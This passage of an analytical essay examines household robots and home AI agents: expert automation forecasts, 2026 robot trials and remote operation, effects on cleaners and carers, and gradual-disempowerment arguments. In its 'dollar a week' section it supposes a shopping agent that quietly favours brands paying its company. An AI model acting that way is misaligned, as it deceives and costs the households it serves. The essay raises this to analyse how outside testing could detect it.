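The experts' estimates varied widely. The most pessimistic expert expected machines to be able to take over 9% of the time spent on domestic work within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72%. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%. The article describes the British ten-year estimates as 33% higher, but 42% is about 17% higher than 36%. The 33% figure fits the five-year estimates, which were 32% for British experts and 24% for Japanese experts.

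British men were more optimistic than British women (46% against 38%), whereas Japanese men were slightly less optimistic than Japanese women (35% against 38%). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men see less need for expensive machines because they do so little housework, only 18% as much as women. Some of the men did write that demand would be low at such prices. But the experts were not a random sample, and this explanation is still a guess. Estimates also differed by profession. Experts in corporate laboratories and start-ups, who are closest to building the products, expected 35%, while those on the business side expected 42%.

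The researchers had told the experts to consider only what was technically possible, but many couldn't separate that from what people would accept, especially for care. One called childcare "the very last thing society will ever accept" from a machine. The low figures for care therefore reflect what the experts thought people would accept as well as what they thought robots could do.

### What household robots can do in late 2026

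The period covered by the five-year forecasts has now passed. The forecasts look about right for floors, since the Oxford residents did 31% to 45% less cleaning by hand, although tidying up for the robot took some of the time saved. Home agents can already suggest and place grocery orders, but it is unclear how much time this saves. Most of the other chores require handling objects.

The best data on robots with hands come from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026 it tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 56% of trials succeeded, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The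 robots did better at making beds (67%) than at tidying toys (40%), according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026).

A robot that fails 44% of the time can still be useful if its failures are harmless, such as a half-made bed. If a chore takes a person ten minutes and checking the robot's work takes one, the person spends an average of 5.4 minutes checking and redoing failed jobs (1 + 0.44 × 10). If each failure also leaves a mess that takes another ten minutes to clear up, such as a dropped casserole, the average rises to 9.8 minutes and the robot is hardly worth having.

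Other robots depend on people who aren't in the house. NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, says operators will steer it at first, which has raised doubts about privacy. In October it was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Such a robot frees the household from a chore by passing it to a remote worker. In the survey of household robots, people also felt less control over a robot that a hired operator steered than over one that they steered or taught themselves.

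Remote control is also expensive. If an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about eight hours a week, with nothing left for the robot itself. The company therefore has to make the robot do most of the work alone or hire operators where wages are lower.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a robot does by itself. 钟's *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (2026) cites a *WIRED* report that 1X's engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a demonstration video. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten robot videos from six makers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, and five gave no information either way.

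Few homes have any of these machines. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub, which cites Counterpoint Research and attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and public venues. Even if all of them had gone to American homes, fewer than one household in 3,000 would have one. Full automation is still far off, but the jump from 9% to 56% in Figure's test is a reason not to assume it will take decades.

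### Who would get the free time

Whether a robot gives someone more free time depends on what they earn. Suppose a household pays $499 a month, or about $115 a week, for a robot that saves five hours of chores a week. Someone who takes home $60 an hour earns that in less than two hours, so they gain more than three hours of free time. At $15 an hour, they would have to work nearly eight hours to pay for the robot, and would have more free time if they did the chores themselves.

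People can also pay by the visit. The San Francisco service Gatsby charges $150 for a humanoid robot to clean an apartment, so weekly cleaning would cost $7,800 a year. Cheaper robots are available, but they require more work from their owners. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, which costs $1,688 and learns tasks that its owner customises. Its maker planned a second batch of 100.

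The price of home robots will probably fall, as the prices of earlier machines did. Seventy per cent of American homes had a vacuum cleaner by 1960. Until robots are affordable, though, people without one could be worse off than before if standards rise. A landlord who gets used to spotless flats from tenants with robots may start to find fault with a tenant who cleans by hand.

The expert forecasts suggest that parents of small children would save a smaller share of their household work than couples without children. For example, a couple without children who spent 10 hours a week cooking, 5 cleaning and 3 shopping for groceries could save 8.7 of those 18 hours, or almost half, at the ten-year estimates. Parents who spent 10 hours cooking, 5 cleaning and 15 washing, feeding and dressing children could save 10 of their 30 hours, or a third. They would still have about twice as much work left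 as the couple.

If machines cut the time spent on every chore by the same proportion, women would gain more hours than men because women do more of the chores. In the UK, working-age men do about 56% as much domestic work as women. If a woman does 20 hours a week and her partner does 11, a 39% cut would save her nearly 8 hours and him just over 4. She would still do most of the remaining work, and he might spend some of the time he saved on digital housekeeping.

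### Cleaners and carers

Automation could affect people who do housework for pay much more than it affects the families who employ them. A cleaner might work three hours a week in each of ten homes. If robots took over half of the work, each family would save an hour and a half of wages a week, while the cleaner would lose 15 hours of work and half her income. To replace that income, she would have to find ten more families while other cleaners were also looking for new clients.

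If automation lowers the price of cleaning, families might ask for more of it, as they wanted more laundry done once they had washing machines. But the extra laundry didn't save laundresses' jobs, because housewives did it themselves with the machines.

Domestic service in the United States declined for more than one reason. Cowan notes that servants' wages were rising as their numbers fell, and that unmarried daughters and aunts were finding jobs in town. Displacement by machines would normally lower wages, so many servants probably left because they had found something better. Today's cleaners may not have that choice, especially migrants whose visas or language skills limit the work they can do. Falling pay for cleaners would be an early sign that robots were displacing them.

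Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention that automation could reduce demand for domestic and care workers in ageing societies and leave fewer openings for migrants from poorer countries. But with remotely operated robots, a woman who would have moved abroad to clean houses could do the work from her own town and go home to her children in the evening. She would probably earn less than a cleaner working on site, and would have less protection if the labour law of the customer's country didn't cover her.

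Care workers seem less likely than cleaners to lose work to automation. The experts expected adult care to be automated less than cleaning, and the English telecare trial found no drop in the number of weeks of paid care. Carers could still lose work if councils cut visits in the hope that technology will replace them.

### An old fear and a newer version of it

So far the question has been who wins and who loses. Some writers fear that nearly everyone could lose control together.

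E. M. Forster described a society of fully automated homes in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, baths and conversation at the push of a button. Nobody understands the whole Machine. When it begins to fail, the bathwater smells and the music has odd noises in it. People complain at first, then get used to the faults. The Machine's repair system also breaks down, and when the Machine stops, the people who live in it die. The only survivors are some of those who live on the earth's surface.

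*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, think and take part. If AI takes over these roles step by step, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people may be unable to change course. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or any single decision that looks like a mistake.

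Neither work is mainly about housework. Applied to homes, the argument is that households let AI systems make most of their routine decisions and then lose the skill and habit of making them. A few companies run the systems, so a fault in one system, or a company's wish to earn more, affects millions of homes at once, and the residents can do little about it.

### Would households hand over most decisions?

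People have so far been reluctant to automate their homes fully. No more than about a quarter of the Australian households wanted technology to manage their electricity for them. In the Oxford trial, only one household in ten let the robot vacuum follow a schedule. The others decided when it should start and then let it do the work, which is a common way to use a machine.

People can delegate a decision without losing control of it. A family that lets an agent plan its meals keeps control if it can see the plan, change it and stop using the agent without much trouble.

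But households can hand over most decisions without ever choosing to. A family might let an agent reorder washing powder in January, plan weekday dinners in March and pick an energy supplier in June. Each step makes sense but leaves the family a little less familiar with how the house runs. Agents also spare people the setup work that put many of them off older equipment, so it is more plausible now than the surveys suggest that households will hand over most decisions.

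### Would they forget how to decide?

Electricity and piped water are the best reason to doubt that losing household skills to automation would do much harm. Few people in rich countries can keep a coal stove going overnight or would know how to find safe water outdoors. They depend completely on utility companies, and almost nobody would go back to living without them. If losing those skills did so little harm, perhaps losing the habit of planning meals would do little harm as well.

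The comparison with a water company is imperfect because a home agent makes choices for the resident, while a water company has no say in when people wash. Someone who can't purify water can still tell that it smells wrong, but a resident needs some practice at choosing to judge whether the agent chose well. A person who has never planned a week's food may not notice that the agent's plan is expensive or repetitive.

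Studies of handed-over skills support a modest version of this step. They provide weak evidence that experienced people permanently lose abilities, and better evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the task. For homes, the greater concern would be children who grow up without ever running a household. None of the studies tested whether people lose the general habit of making decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists risks to human autonomy among the effects of AI on society. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. The report treats these risks separately from loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Its evidence concerns AI tools generally, and gives little indication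 of whether people who leave household decisions to AI will get worse at larger ones, such as how to vote. People may even make important decisions better if they have fewer small ones to make.

### Would a few companies run the systems?

Real households can choose between Google, Amazon, Apple, the device makers and free programs such as Home Assistant, whereas Forster's story has only one Machine. A company that treats its customers badly risks losing them, and common standards make it easier for them to leave. Kulveit and colleagues' concern that institutions will stop needing people applies less to the home than to the job market, because companies that sell home agents still need customers. It would apply more to households that had lost their income to automation and had nothing to spend.

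Competition helps less if the rivals depend on the same supplier. Suppose five companies each serve a fifth of homes. If each has its own servers, a failure at one company affects 20% of homes. If all five rent servers from one cloud company, or use the same AI model, a single failure can affect all the homes, whatever brand they use.

A family may also find it harder to leave a household agent than to choose one. After ten years, the agent has records of which child hates mushrooms, when the boiler makes a noise and who has a key. A family that switches to a rival without these records has to supply the information again, and may no longer remember all of it.

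Electricity and water suggest that people can rely on a few suppliers without losing control. In many places, households can't choose their water company, but they accept this because the law usually sets standards for the water, limits its price and restricts when the company can cut them off. Companies that provide home agents have no comparable duty to keep serving a household. If home agents become as necessary as water, the case for such rules will be stronger, whether or not the market is competitive.

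### One fault in a million homes

The outages of 2025 and 2026 showed that a fault at one company can affect many homes at once. This matters even if the total number of failures stays the same. For example, a region might have a million homes whose heating fails for one day a year on average, and enough engineers and spare heaters to help 5,000 homes a day.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
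|---|---|---|
| Days without heating in a year, all homes together | 1 million | 1 million |
| Homes without heating on a bad day | About 2,740 | 1 million |
| Share that can get help that day | Nearly all | 0.5% |

Even if the average family loses heating for one day a year either way, a fault shared by many homes is harder to cope with than separate faults. An old man whose heating fails on its own can get an engineer or sleep at his daughter's, but a shared fault leaves her house cold too.

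Shared systems partly make up for this because a company can correct a software fault in a million homes with one update, while a million separate boilers would each need a visit. The company can also afford better engineers and back-up equipment than a household can. If separate boilers each failed for one day a year and the shared system failed for one day in ten years, homes on the shared system would lose a tenth as much heating. For lights and music, that kind of improvement is clearly worthwhile, but for heating it depends on when the failure happens. A single night without heating at minus 15 degrees, with no help available, could do more harm than ten scattered failures that neighbours and engineers could deal with.

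The cheapest protection is a manual fallback in each home, such as a control on the boiler itself, so that a fault in a system many homes share doesn't turn off everyone's heat. Electricity grids and water mains already carry this risk, which is why hospitals keep generators.

### A dollar a week

A company's commercial aims can spread through homes the way a fault can, and they are harder to notice. Suppose a company's agent buys groceries for ten million households and slightly favours brands that pay the company. If this cost each household a dollar a week, the total would be $520 million a year, yet few households would notice, and those that did might not bother to change agents.

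Supermarkets have long charged brands for good positions on the shelf, but shoppers can still see the cheaper packet on the shelf below. A household whose agent does the shopping may never see the alternatives, so it may not notice if the agent favours brands that pay for placement. Competition works poorly in that case, because customers who can't detect the loss have no reason to choose an agent that treats brands impartially.

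Outsiders could detect it, however. A consumer group could give the same shopping list to several agents for a hundred invented households and compare the bills. Regulators could require agents to reveal when a brand has paid for placement. In Forster's story, nobody outside the Machine could test it, but a society with automated homes could have many outside testers if companies gave them access or the law required it.

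### What people would do with the time

Even if every step of the argument holds, people might accept machines making more of their decisions in exchange for free time. Someone who works full time and spends another 20 hours a week on housework has little time for anything else. If an agent and a robot took over 8 of those 20 hours, that person could see friends, study, rest or go to a council meeting. An assessment that counts only the decisions that move from residents to machines omits this gain.

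Full automation may free less time than expected, because rising standards and new chores absorbed much of the time that earlier machines saved. Paid work could also take up some of the freed time if rents and prices rise to levels that households can afford only when every adult works the extra hours.

The people in Forster's story spend their plentiful free time on lectures and conversation, and none of them learns how the Machine works as a whole. A real society wouldn't need everyone to learn how its machines work. The customers who bought Insteon and restarted its servers also helped owners who knew nothing about servers. Such rescues are possible only if some people have kept up the skill, and if the company and the law allow them access to the systems.
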